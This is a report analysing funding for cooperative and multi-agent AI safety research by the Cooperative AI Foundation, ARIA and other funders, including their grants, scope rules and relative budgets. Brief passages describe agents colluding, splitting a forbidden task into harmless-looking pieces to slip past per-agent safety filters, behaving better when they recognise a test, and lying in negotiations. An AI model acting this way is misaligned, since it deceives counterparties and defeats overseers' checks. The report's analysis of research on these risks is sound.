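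This leaves out much of miscoordination, one of the three failure modes in CAIF's taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues. The omission makes some sense, because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents become more capable. In *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, CAIF also argues that few crucial problems require agents to coordinate on the first attempt, with no chance to learn about each other. An exception might be two self-driving cars with different driving habits that must make way for an ambulance behind them, and CAIF invites applicants to argue for high-stakes cases like this.

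CAIF excludes the problem of aligning one agent with one human principal, even though it technically involves two agents. CAIF also limits its scope with the slogan "AI for cooperation", as opposed to "cooperation for AI". A tool that helps governments bargain over carbon emissions could count as cooperative AI, but helping two companies cooperate to build a new AI model wouldn't necessarily.

To qualify, even a tool for peace talks has to deal directly with the parties' conflicting interests. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, CAIF names text summarisation among the uses that mostly won't qualify, so software that only summarised the delegates' speeches would probably be ineligible.

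CAIF also prefers work that could have very large effects over narrower applications, and gives coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of work it considers too narrow. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues had used the example of a self-driving car trying to cross several lanes of traffic to explain the whole field. Five years later, a proposal to solve only that problem would have had a poor chance of funding from the foundation their work helped to create. CAIF makes an exception in the area of human cooperation for researchers who use self-driving cars as a test case for general conclusions.

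The two high-priority areas rest on a distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to keep a promise and still break it whenever breaking it is to its advantage. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, CAIF proposes evaluating such components separately as an alternative to measuring cooperative behaviour directly. Researchers would study how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and how strongly a particular agent has that property. As an example of such an effect, CAIF cites a finding by Piatti and colleagues that agents used shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

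Cooperative behaviour alone can be misleading. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that always cooperates does well with a copy of itself but loses every time to an agent that always betrays. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)*, CAIF argues that hardly anyone would deploy such a cooperator in the real world, so it wants propensities that lead to good outcomes even when some other agents are exploiters. It includes punitiveness among the propensities worth studying, because a willingness to punish can deter exploiters in some settings but start feuds in others.

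The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also has preferences about methods. Many proposals it rejected used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and reviewers doubted that the results would carry over to larger or more complex systems. For benchmarks, CAIF is particularly interested in agents built on language models, though it accepts multi-agent reinforcement learning in certain cases. These preferences may reflect good judgement about where AI is going, but they put researchers from an established branch of the field at a disadvantage, even when they work on the problems CAIF cares about.

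### Four proposals under these rules

The following proposals are invented, but each resembles something that CAIF explicitly discusses.

Suppose a university team seeks funding to stop one firm's 500 delivery robots from blocking each other on pavements. The proposal would fail the foundation's requirement for different objectives, because the firm owns every robot and can reward them all for parcels delivered per hour. Adding a rival firm's robots, which compete for the same space, would create conflicting interests, but reviewers would probably still find the application too narrow. The team's best chance would be to use the pavement as a test case for a more general problem, such as how agents with different owners share a crowded resource.

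Another team wants to teach an AI assistant when to check with its user before spending money. The foundation would reject this project as out of scope before considering its quality, because it involves only one agent and one principal. It may still be the most useful of the four projects to an ordinary person. The team could instead apply with a study of what happens when two users' assistants bargain with each other.

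The proposal that best fits CAIF's priorities is a study of when language models negotiating for rival companies start to threaten each other. The companies' interests conflict, and CAIF lists avoiding severe conflict between AI systems as an example of the large-scale benefit it wants. The study fits both high-priority areas, because making a believable threat is a capability and choosing to make one is a propensity.

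The proposal's main obstacle is risk. CAIF would probably reject it if the team planned to publish a training method that made threats more convincing. A test that detects threats, along with a way to resist them, would be much easier to defend. Even then, reviewers should ask whether a developer could use the test as a training target to make a model better at extortion. The team also has to show that its findings will apply to more advanced models, preferably when more than two of them interact.

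Finally, a start-up and a university propose a marketplace where agents hire each other under self-enforcing contracts, and they hope to patent the mechanism. The proposal is within scope, because the agents have different owners and CAIF explicitly wants secure ways for agents to make contracts. It fails on neglectedness, because investors would probably pay for it. The applicants could reply that investors will pay for a fast marketplace but not for protection against agents colluding in ways that harm outsiders. That would be a good reason to drop the patent and apply for funding to study only that protection.

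### Faster decisions and wrongly rejected ideas

Listing specific research areas helps people decide whether to apply, but it excludes ideas that CAIF didn't think to list. CAIF invited researchers to suggest areas for future calls, but that does little for those who need funding now. Still, the 2024 call was as broad as CAIF could make it and produced only three grants, so in practice the list narrowed what CAIF funded less than it might seem.

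CAIF's changes to the selection process are harder to judge. Besides the two-stage application, CAIF added a track for early-career researchers, with grants of up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year, where it would consider the benefit to a promising person's career as well as the value of the project. Both changes are sensible responses to a round in which many proposals had good ideas but none was ready to fund as submitted.

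The Cooperative AI Foundation decided to reject more proposals early and stop giving comments to applicants rejected at the first stage, so that it would have more time to help the strongest applicants revise. It expected to cut the resources it spent on early stages by about 40%, and accepted that it would wrongly reject a few promising proposals as a result. It argued that the amount of impactful research it brings about matters more than avoiding every mistaken rejection, which would take too many resources.

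Suppose reviewers have 100 days for a funding round. They spend 60 days on careful screening, which catches all ten promising proposals, and 40 days helping the applicants improve them. Three become good enough to fund. If the reviewers cut screening by 40%, to 36 days, they miss one promising proposal but have 64 days to help with the other nine. If their help is as productive per day as before, nearly five become good enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how less careful screening could lead to more good research.

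The argument fails if the missed proposal was worth more than everything the extra help produced. CAIF considers this unlikely because exceptional proposals "tend to be easily identified". That may be true of excellent proposals on familiar topics, but an unfamiliar idea is harder to recognise, especially in two pages, and CAIF accepts that it is difficult to predict which directions will matter. CAIF could check by giving a full review to a small random sample of the pre-proposals it would otherwise reject. If reviewers hardly ever wanted to fund one, its confidence would be justified.

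Moving recommendations from outside advisers to staff involves a similar trade-off. CAIF gains consistency, but the same few people's blind spots will recur in every round, whereas a changing committee's blind spots varied. Advisers can still make independent recommendations. Under the 2024 arrangements, the trustees made the final decision on any grant above £50,000, and CAIF's two-person executive team decided on smaller ones. At least half of CAIF's past grants were above that threshold.

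After the January 2025 deadline, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reported a "high volume of strong proposals", so many that it postponed the next deadline until late 2025 or early 2026. This suggests that at least some of the changes worked, but CAIF introduced them all together, so nobody can tell whether the clearer scope mattered more than the shorter first application or the early-career track.

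The programme's success also made it less open. CAIF had planned two rounds a year, already down from four. Its list of closed calls shows no research grant deadline between January 2025 and the joint fund's deadline in August 2026. A researcher who missed the January 2025 deadline therefore seems to have waited more than 18 months for the next one, and by then the scope had changed.

### Changes in the 2026 calls

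The Cooperative AI Foundation was more flexible with PhD students than with grant applicants. For its 2026 PhD fellowship, it kept the main scope rules from the 2025 grants but treated the list of research areas as examples, and it welcomed governance as well as technical work. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 240 people applied and 14 got places.

Some of those fellows could receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open until 20 December 2026, doesn't cover living expenses. It is therefore less likely to make a PhD possible for someone who couldn't otherwise afford one, and more likely to go to students who would have done the research anyway. That is a drawback by the foundation's own standard of neglectedness, though smaller awards can also reach more people.

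The 2026 joint call is narrower. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners organised it into four clusters: realistic environments for testing agents, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and methods for overseeing and controlling groups of agents. They particularly emphasise the testing environments, because researchers need them to evaluate and compare work in the other clusters. For reasons of tractability, they would rather strengthen the infrastructure that agents already use than fund replacements, since established systems are hard to displace.

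The call excludes some work that CAIF had welcomed a year earlier. CAIF's *Out-of-Scope Topics* include AI for human cooperation, so the mediator for climate talks no longer qualifies. The call also excludes philosophical and policy papers with no technical element, and work on toy systems unless applicants have a credible way to extend their results to realistic agents. The team studying threats would also fall outside the call if it trained models to make fewer threats but tested them only in pairs, because the partners want to know how such training affects whole systems of agents.

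The joint fund's partners also exclude work that mainly aims to increase agents' capabilities, explicitly including "general cooperative capabilities", without a clear safety motivation. This is striking because CAIF's mission is to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. The rule is a stricter form of differential progress, since in 2025 applicants had to show that a cooperative skill would do more good than harm, and now the safety benefit has to be the main purpose.

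The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners assess "philanthropic fit" by asking whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. A patentable marketplace still fails this test, but open research on how to stop agents colluding in one could do well, even though companies make money from marketplaces. This more precise test improves on the 2025 rule, because a profitable topic can still contain safety problems that no company has much reason to solve.

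CAIF shares responsibility for these exclusions with its partners, who say they left out some topics because people are pursuing them through other channels. CAIF is still interested in human cooperation. In August 2026, its blog published lessons from a workshop on AI for democracy, less than two weeks after the deadline for a fund that excludes the subject.

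## Which problems the grants have gone to

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF, 2024) described 12 research grants in a list last updated in December 2024. In July 2025 it added five more and mentioned another four that it had yet to describe. There may be a later list, since CAIF's blog index includes a post on awarded grants dated April 2026. The 17 described grants are a good guide to what CAIF funded up to the middle of 2025, but not to everything it has funded since.

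### Seventeen grants by type of failure

CAIF published the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues but doesn't sort its grants by it. The classification below is this report's own and is based on CAIF's one-paragraph summaries. Work on agents with partly different goals is classified as conflict unless the concern is collusion. Dollar figures assume $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar.

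| Failure mode | Grants | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 12 | $2.60 million |
| Miscoordination | 1 | $0.12 million |
| Collusion | 0 | None |
| No single failure mode | 2 | $0.54 million |
| Outside the taxonomy | 2 | $0.45 million |
| All grants | 17 | $3.70 million |

About 70% of the money has gone to work on conflict. CAIF made most of these awards before publishing its 2025 guidelines, where it told applicants that it was much less likely to rate work on fully cooperative agents highly for impact. It was therefore largely writing down a preference it already had.

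The picture is more uneven when we sort the same grants by their main risk factor, the mechanism that could produce the failure.

| Main risk factor | Grants | Approximate sum | What the researchers study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | 4 | $1.22 million | Agents' intentions (Halpern); how people judge helping and hindering (Gerstenberg and Sadigh); negotiation and deception (Jaques and Levine); unfamiliar partners (Vinitsky) |
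| Destabilising dynamics | 3 | $0.42 million | Agents that adapt to each other's learning (Foerster and Schroeder de Witt; Khan; Barfuss) |
| Commitment and trust | 3 | $0.34 million | A contest on bargaining and enforcement (Hadfield-Menell); commitment by a leader (Gerstgrasser and Parkes); coercion (Hatz) |
| Selection pressures | 1 | $0.10 million | Whether training produces spite (Taylor) |
| Network effects | 0 | None | |
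| Emergent agency | 0 | None | |
| Multi-agent security | 0 | None | |
| No single factor | 4 | $1.18 million | Game theory (Conitzer); measures of cooperation (Chakraborty and Wellman); norms (Kleiman-Weiner); international security (SIPRI, a peace research institute) |
| Outside the taxonomy | 2 | $0.45 million | Combining people's preferences (Procaccia); humanitarian negotiation (Doshi-Velez) |

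No grant is mainly devoted to network effects, emergent agency or multi-agent security, and selection pressures have one small grant. The three projects on destabilising dynamics all study agents that learn from or influence one another, but none is mainly about crashes or runaway feedback, so the problem is less well covered than it looks.

Some of the grants could reasonably be classified differently. Wolfram Barfuss of the University of Bonn studies how a large group affects its members' cooperativeness and vice versa, which is close to emergent agency. Counting that grant there would give emergent agency about 5% of the money. Eugene Vinitsky's grant at New York University is counted under conflict because its test is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players' interests conflict. It could also go under miscoordination, since the project aims to have agents pick up a new partner's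 conventions quickly. Conflict would still have 66% of the money without it. No plausible reclassification would give collusion or multi-agent security a large share.

CAIF made at least 12 of the 17 awards before its taxonomy came out in February 2025, so the gaps don't show that it ignored the taxonomy. It has also started to fill some of them through its PhD fellowships. CAIF says one 2026 fellow will study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will build decoy agents that probe for collusion. The four grants it hadn't yet described may also address some of the gaps, since Caltech lists multi-agent security among the subjects of the 2025 call.

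The table also leaves out $3 million that the Cooperative AI Foundation's backer gave directly to Conitzer's game theory lab, according to the foundation's announcement. If that sum is added to the 17 grants, the lab's share is more than half of the total.

### What the money bought

Some grants mainly paid for a researcher's time. CAIF gave £166,370 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to become the first postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford, so that the lab could grow faster. The lab studies agents that have to account for how others are learning. Those others include people, whose varied norms are hard for an AI system to follow. A funder that pays for a postdoc gives up some control over which problems get studied, because researchers can change subject as they learn more.

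Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 for a narrower project to develop better ways to find Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and the others then choose their best responses. The leader can be one of the agents or the person who designs the rules.

Suppose two fishing agents share a lake. Overfishing earns an agent an extra $10 and costs the other $15, so both overfish and each ends up $5 worse off than if neither had. If the designer commits to a $12 charge for overfishing, each agent would lose $2 by doing it, so both hold back and nobody pays the charge. With a charge of only $8, overfishing still gains an agent $2, so both continue and each ends up $13 worse off than if neither had overfished.

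The calculation is easy here because we know the payoffs. In a complex environment, the designer has to try a charge, wait for the agents to learn how to respond, and then try another. Repeating the agents' learning for each charge soon takes a lot of computation. The Harvard researchers planned to develop a new method to address this and test it in simulated economies.

Ariel Procaccia, also at Harvard, received $233,264 to study how one AI system should act for a group of people who want different things, a question the taxonomy leaves out. The system first infers each person's preferences from their behaviour and then has to combine them. Adding up everyone's satisfaction is unreliable because nobody knows whether a satisfaction score of 9 means the same for one person as for another.

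One of Procaccia's solutions is to choose the policy with the highest Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities. Say policy A gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, while policy B gives each of them 4. Adding the scores favours A by 10 to 8, but multiplying them favours B by 16 to 9. If Ann describes every preference ten times as strongly, B still wins by the same ratio, 160 to 90, so she doesn't get a better result. Procaccia's other approach uses voting, which needs only each person's ranking of the options.

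Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, received £74,344 to study how AI agents might acquire goals such as spite. If a model earns a point during training whenever it finishes ahead of a rival, it could learn to do well for itself or to hurt the rival, and its score wouldn't necessarily show which. Taylor's project investigates whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal in this kind of training if its earlier data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could make spite less likely by changing that data. The center also published Clifton's agenda on conflict, so the money went to an organisation that had helped to name the problem being studied.

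CAIF made a much larger award, $450,000, to Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington and Sergey Levine of Berkeley for a benchmark of how language models behave in conversations with people. The benchmark would measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and how well a model understands the other party. The researchers hoped to use the results to defend against deceptive models and develop better methods of cooperation.

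Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard has the most obvious users. Humanitarian workers often have to negotiate with several armed groups and officials over many rounds, and their notes are scattered across case files. The $213,707 grant pays for language models to extract the important facts from those notes and for a learning algorithm to suggest which coalitions to build. The team plans to test the system with lay users in invented scenarios, then with frontline negotiators.

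### The 2026 joint call

The $10 million joint call targets much of what the Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier grants missed. In its research agenda, the foundation and its partners ask for work on collusion, failures that cascade through networks, attacks that spread from one agent to another, and collective goals that no individual agent has. If the partners spend the full amount, the round will be worth about 2.7 times all 17 earlier grants combined.

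Its four priority areas are meant to build on each other, starting with testbeds. The partners want simulations that include many realistic agents and let researchers compare methods, study dangerous behaviour safely, and work out when the results will hold in the real world. Realistic agents make large simulations expensive. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 agents, each of which calls a frontier model 50 times a day for 30 simulated days. At a hypothetical price of two cents a call, one run costs $30,000, and ten runs would use up the largest Tier 1 grant, leaving nothing for salaries. A smaller model trained to imitate the frontier one might cut the cost by 90%, but that wouldn't help if it imitated collusion badly, however well it imitated ordinary conversation. The partners invite proposals on this problem.

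In the science of agent networks, they want to know how individual agents' properties affect the whole system, and whether there are "phase transitions", where a slight increase in a population's size or connectedness suddenly changes its behavior. They also want usable definitions of collective agency, because some existing ones require more observations and experiments than anyone could carry out. A more immediate worry is that a group of agents could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that a safety filter checking each agent separately would miss it.

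For infrastructure, the partners are interested in problems that arise from differences between software agents and people. For example, an agent's owner can escape a bad reputation by deleting the agent and launching a copy under a new name, which is harder for a human trader to do. The partners won't fund people who apply human reputation systems or blockchain identities to agents without dealing with such differences. They are more hopeful about one advantage of software, which is that an agent can delegate a promise to a smaller program whose code the other side can inspect.

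The last area, oversight and control, covers tools that detect collusion from incomplete records, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and limit the damage. For example, an operator might cap how quickly agents can act, or prevent them from all acting at once. These tools have to work when no one company owns all the agents, so the partners exclude solutions that need one overseer with control over everybody.

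They also exclude technical work on inequality between people who can deploy powerful agents and people who can't, because they consider it a separate agenda. Defences against jailbreaks and malicious web pages are out of scope when they concern a single agent.

At least three of CAIF's 17 earlier grants would probably not qualify under these rules. Doshi-Velez's project helps humans cooperate, Procaccia's is about aligning one system, and SIPRI's is a non-technical study meant to inform diplomats. Several others used simple games, so their applicants would have needed a credible way to extend the results to realistic language-model agents.

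The partners in the call name three papers as inspiration, which came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and CAIF, all partners themselves. The partners also cite more than a dozen earlier works, going back to 1986, but they based the list of what they will fund largely on their own publications.

The call describes the work the partners wanted to fund, but not which projects received grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and its list of blog posts up to 9 September includes no announcement of recipients. The money could pay for ten projects of the maximum size or 33 Tier 1 projects of the maximum size, and either choice could leave some of the four areas with very little.

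### ARIA's cryptographers

ARIA has chosen its first teams for Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents make secure deals for their users. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams building tools and describes two more working on theory.

ARIA's nearly £50 million funds three tracks. In the Arena, agents compete under attack for £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season, and winners must publish their agents' code to collect the money. The second track funds open-source tools, at £200,000 to £2 million per project. The theory track offers £100,000 to £300,000 for small projects and about £2–3 million for each of three research centres. A single centre could receive about as much as all 17 CAIF grants combined.

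Most of the chosen projects are about security. Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is building a "security reasoner" to design protocols for agents. Samuele Marro's project at the Institute for Decentralized AI automates the design of rules for interaction. A team at the RDI Foundation is testing how well agents can audit cryptographic protocols. Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure.

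Two teams work on physical systems. Amanda Prorok's group at Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements to certify which policy, or set of learned behaviours, a robot is following, so that others don't have to rely on its owner's word. Matta, a manufacturing company, is providing other teams with data from autonomous manufacturing.

One of the theory teams studies "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof along with each answer. If someone asks one whether 8,051 is prime, it could answer no and add that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The user can check the multiplication without trusting the model. Few questions are this easy to check, and the research is partly about how widely the method can be applied. The other team is investigating whether developers can build confidentiality into an AI system itself.

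ARIA has started with more engineering and much less theory than it planned. It had expected to fund four to six tooling teams and at least seven theory teams. The balance may change because ARIA is making further awards every quarter.

ARIA is a partner in the joint call, but it also wants different things from its own researchers. The partners ask applicants to show that companies are unlikely to solve the problem. For Scaling Trust, ARIA welcomes companies as applicants and invites venture capitalists to its events. It will judge tools partly by whether outside organisations adopt them and whether they improve agents' scores in the Arena. This gives the teams good reason to build things that work, but little reason to study harms to people who aren't party to the deal.

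In the taxonomy's terms, ARIA's first awards mostly address information asymmetries, commitment and trust, and multi-agent security. None of the named projects is mainly about emergent agency or the stability of large networks. ARIA has therefore filled one of the three gaps in CAIF's list, with far more money than CAIF has ever had.

### Multi-agent work in broader programmes

Schmidt Sciences, which runs the joint call, also funds multi-agent safety as a small part of a programme mostly about single systems. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), sets out 38 groups of research questions, six of them about multiple agents. Those six fall under the last of the agenda's three aims, which also covers overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers.

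Those six overlap with much of the joint call, including collusion, trusted infrastructure and failures that spread. Schmidt Sciences is also interested in how ordinary alignment failures change when systems interact. For example, if an agent that has learned to seek approval instead of telling the truth reports to another agent with the same flaw, the two might reassure each other until nobody notices a serious mistake. A more sceptical second agent might catch it. Researchers can't tell which effect is more common by studying only one agent.

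This agenda doesn't specify how Schmidt Sciences divides its money. Reviewers could spend half of it on the six multi-agent topics or none, so the share of questions on those topics is weak evidence about their share of the grants.

The Foresight Institute is the most open of these funders to projects that help people cooperate. Its call for multi-agent security covers AI that prevents collusion and manipulation, agents that find and enforce deals good for both sides, and tools that help groups form and act on shared preferences. A team building software for citizens' assemblies could apply there but not to the joint call. Foresight also prioritizes projects that protect vulnerable participants and prevent unhealthy concentrations of influence. The joint call's partners leave a closely related subject to others.

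Foresight had funded work on collusion before the joint call. One project developed ways to detect collusion in large populations of learning agents when the observer can see only some of what they do. Another project built socially complex games for training agents, and Foresight described it as enabling both safety and capabilities research. The joint call's partners would reject such a project unless safety was clearly its main purpose.

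Foresight gives $4.5–5.5 million a year across all its programmes and doesn't say how much goes to multi-agent security. In 2025 it warned applicants that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. One of its listed grantees works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so people who work for one funder in this small field can receive grants from another.

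### Four kinds of solution

The programmes differ both in the failures they focus on and in what they would build. In the earlier example, the hospital's and the school's agents are bargaining over a $2,000 saving on air filters. The school's agent might lie about how much it could save elsewhere to get a larger share.

A researcher who favours behavioural evaluation would put the agent through hundreds of simulated negotiations and measure how often it lies. At least five of CAIF's grants, worth about $1.3 million, pay mainly for such tests or the environments they need, and Schmidt Sciences asks for similar measurements. The hospital could use the results to decide which agents to avoid. But an agent may behave better when it recognises a test, and the school might prefer the agent that lies.

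A theorist of cooperation would try to design a bargain in which an agent gains nothing by lying. Both sides could, for example, agree in advance to split any saving in proportion to their orders, so that the hospital always got $1,200 and the school $800, whatever their agents claimed. But if the school really could save $1,000 elsewhere, it would refuse the joint order, even though a split of $1,100 for the school and $900 for the hospital would have suited both. Conitzer's lab and the Harvard project on Stackelberg equilibria belong to this tradition, which has received most of its money from CAIF and CAIF's backer.

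ARIA's cryptographers might let the school's agent prove that it holds a better offer without revealing who made it. This would make lying about the offer much harder, and neither side would have to trust the other's character. But the proof would cover only what it was designed to cover, so if a friendly supplier issued a sham offer it never meant to honour, the agent could still truthfully prove that the offer existed.

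Monitoring a population of agents would mean looking at thousands of deals and flagging any agent whose "better offers" never lead to a purchase. The joint call has an area for such methods, and Foresight's collusion project took the same approach. Monitoring can catch patterns that are invisible in a single negotiation, but only late. Someone must also be allowed to see the records and punish the offender, which is difficult when the agents belong to many owners in several countries.

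These approaches can support one another. A monitor needs a way to identify agents, and a good theory would help researchers decide which behaviour to test for. The funding is still lopsided, because ARIA has by far the largest budget and has concentrated on secure infrastructure. Someone who looked only at the number of grants could easily think that evaluation was the field's main solution.

### How large the sums are

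CAIF's 17 grants total about a quarter of the $15 million that Macroscopic Ventures committed when CAIF began, a sum CAIF still cites in *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). Research grants are only part of CAIF's spending, which was £1.73 million in 2024 according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Besides the £657,000 in new grants, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists fellowships, a summer school, a contest and an online course among that year's activities.

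Much larger grants have gone to the alignment of single systems. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for rigorous alignment research. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

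This grant is unusually large. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The Alignment Project might be a more typical comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute set up this fund with support from governments, companies and philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences, and it had attracted £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million commitment to the project, about twice the value of all 17 CAIF grants.

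| Programme | Main subject | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| CAIF's 17 listed grants | Cooperative AI | $3.7 million |
| 2026 joint call | Multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Secure coordination between agents | $65 million |
| The Alignment Project | Alignment, mostly of single systems | $35 million |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Alignment, mostly of single systems | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |

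Without ARIA, the alignment programmes in this table have about 14 times as much money as the multi-agent ones. Counting all of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme as multi-agent safety lowers the ratio to about two and a half. The true ratio is probably in between, since much of the work ARIA is funding is ordinary security engineering that would be useful even if nobody worried about AI safety. Some money may also be counted twice, because ARIA could pay its share of the joint call out of Scaling Trust.

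The table omits what AI companies spend internally on either subject, which they don't usually publish. It also doesn't account for the grants' different lengths or for the small part of its money that Resolution can pass on to other researchers. Some alignment research will also help with multi-agent problems, since an agent that reliably tells the truth is easier to bargain with. Even so, a tenth of Resolution's full grant would be more than the joint call and CAIF's 17 grants combined.

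## What it means for a funder to shape a field

A funder shapes a field to the extent that a problem's share of the field's work differs from what it would have been without that funder. A list of grants doesn't show this counterfactual effect, because a funder can pay for a great deal of research without changing what anyone studies. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) uses the same reasoning when it asks whether a single project would happen anyway.

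The definition uses a problem's share of the field because a field can grow without changing its priorities. If research on collusion between AI agents doubles while the rest of multi-agent safety research also doubles, collusion has more researchers but the same share. Using share also accounts for losses. If a funder moves three people from cascading failures to collusion, collusion's share rises and the share for cascading failures falls.

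*Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, an article on science philanthropy, makes the much broader claim that "every funding decision influences the questions researchers ask". The argument is that grants signal to everyone else what is likely to be funded. That's plausible, but the signal may be very weak when a grant goes to a team that would have done the same work with other funding, and someone would have to measure its effect before calling it influence.

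### Five routes and a false one

Funders most often choose among projects that researchers already want to do. Suppose a funder receives ten proposals on collusion and ten on reputation systems, and pays for five of those on collusion. If the other 15 teams give up, the field ends up with five projects on collusion and none on reputation systems. If all 20 teams would have found money somewhere, the funder has changed only who paid for the work, not which problems get studied.

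Redirecting a researcher changes each topic's share of research more than it changes the total amount. When an expert on auctions starts studying collusion, collusion gains a project and another topic loses one.

Funders can also bring in people who would otherwise have worked in a different field, usually by paying for fellowships, courses and doctoral places. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked at the history of several young fields and concluded that this often works. But it also found that fields vary hugely in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside causes, such as changing geopolitical conditions.

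A funder can also change how much others spend on a field. Suppose a foundation puts $2 million into a joint fund for multi-agent safety and its partners add $8 million. The fund's $10 million total doesn't show how much the foundation increased spending on the subject, because that depends on what the partners would have spent otherwise. If they would have spent $6 million on the subject, the foundation has crowded in $2 million, and total spending rises by $4 million. If they would have spent $9 million, the foundation has crowded out $1 million, and total spending rises by only $1 million.

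Finally, a funder can name a problem. An economist who studies cartels and a computer scientist who studies learning agents may never read each other's papers until someone names the problem they share. If the economist then designs an experiment with language models, the name has changed the research, even without a grant.

Relabelling can be mistaken for influence. An economist might run the same experiment as before but put "cooperative AI" in the title because a funder likes the phrase. The title would look the same if the funder had changed the research, so we have to compare the work's questions and methods before and after the funding.

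*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* includes 18 comments from researchers in several countries who describe tailoring their ideas, topics and methods to what seems likely to get funded. One medical researcher described scientists writing large proposals mainly for income and spending a small part of the money on the research they care about. Tailoring can change the research as well as its description.

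*Science under Threat* (2026) found signs of relabelling in the opposite direction, with researchers removing words that had become unwelcome. It examined economics papers after US federal agencies flagged terms related to gender, race and the environment. Economists more exposed to federal funding used the flagged environmental words less, but a topic analysis found no matching decline in environmental research. The estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with researchers dropping the words and keeping the subject. A search for the flagged words alone would have suggested that federal policy had driven economists away from environmental research.

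### Ten funded projects

Suppose that without a certain funder, multi-agent safety would have 100 projects, 20 of them on collusion. The funder pays for ten collusion projects. Six would have happened anyway, three come from researchers who would otherwise have studied something else in the field, and one comes from a newcomer.

The funder's gross influence is the ten projects it would list in its annual report, but its net influence is four, because collusion grows from 20 projects to 24. The other topics fall from 80 to 77, so the field grows from 100 projects to 101 and collusion's share rises from 20% to 23.8%. If each project cost $200,000, the funder spent $2 million, or $500,000 for each project collusion gained.

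Now suppose that two of the six were only relabelled, because their teams had always studied collusion but used to call it "price coordination". An observer who searches for the word "collusion" would find 18 projects in the world without the funder and 24 with it, and would credit the funder with six, although the true gain is still four.

| Method of counting | Share without the funder | Share with the funder | Gain |
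|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the funder with all ten projects | 14 of 91 (15.4%) | 24 of 101 (23.8%) | 8.4 points |
| Search for the word "collusion" | 18 of 100 (18.0%) | 24 of 101 (23.8%) | 5.8 points |
| Compare the work itself | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 24 of 101 (23.8%) | 3.8 points |

Relabelling could also mean that the two teams called their work collusion research but never studied collusion. In that case, the funder paid for only eight real collusion projects, and the total number of such projects rose from 18 to 22. Its gross influence is smaller, but its net influence is again four projects.

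The six projects that would have happened anyway may still matter, because whoever would have paid for them can now spend that money on something else. If that money funds six more projects in the field, none of them on collusion, collusion's share is 24 of 107 projects, or 22.4%. That removes more than a third of the gain in share, and the funder has in effect paid for six projects it didn't choose.

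### The price of moving a biomedical scientist

In the example, one ordinary grant was enough to get three researchers to change topic. The economist Kyle Myers made the best-known attempt to measure the actual cost of such changes, studying the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research.

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the NIH also issues targeted calls. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that these calls set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they often use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. This makes the calls a good test of whether funders can shape a field, since the staff are asking for work that scientists weren't already proposing.

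*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) mainly examines how scientists weigh money against staying close to their previous work. Its online appendix describes 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, and scientists applied in about one in 1,800 of them. For each pairing, Myers used an algorithm to score how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer.

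Similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more. Making a project one standard deviation less similar put scientists off as much as cutting its expected funding to a quarter. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a DNA vaccine for the monkey version of HIV. The virologist would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the typical project over the very similar one, even though the two look almost the same to an outsider.

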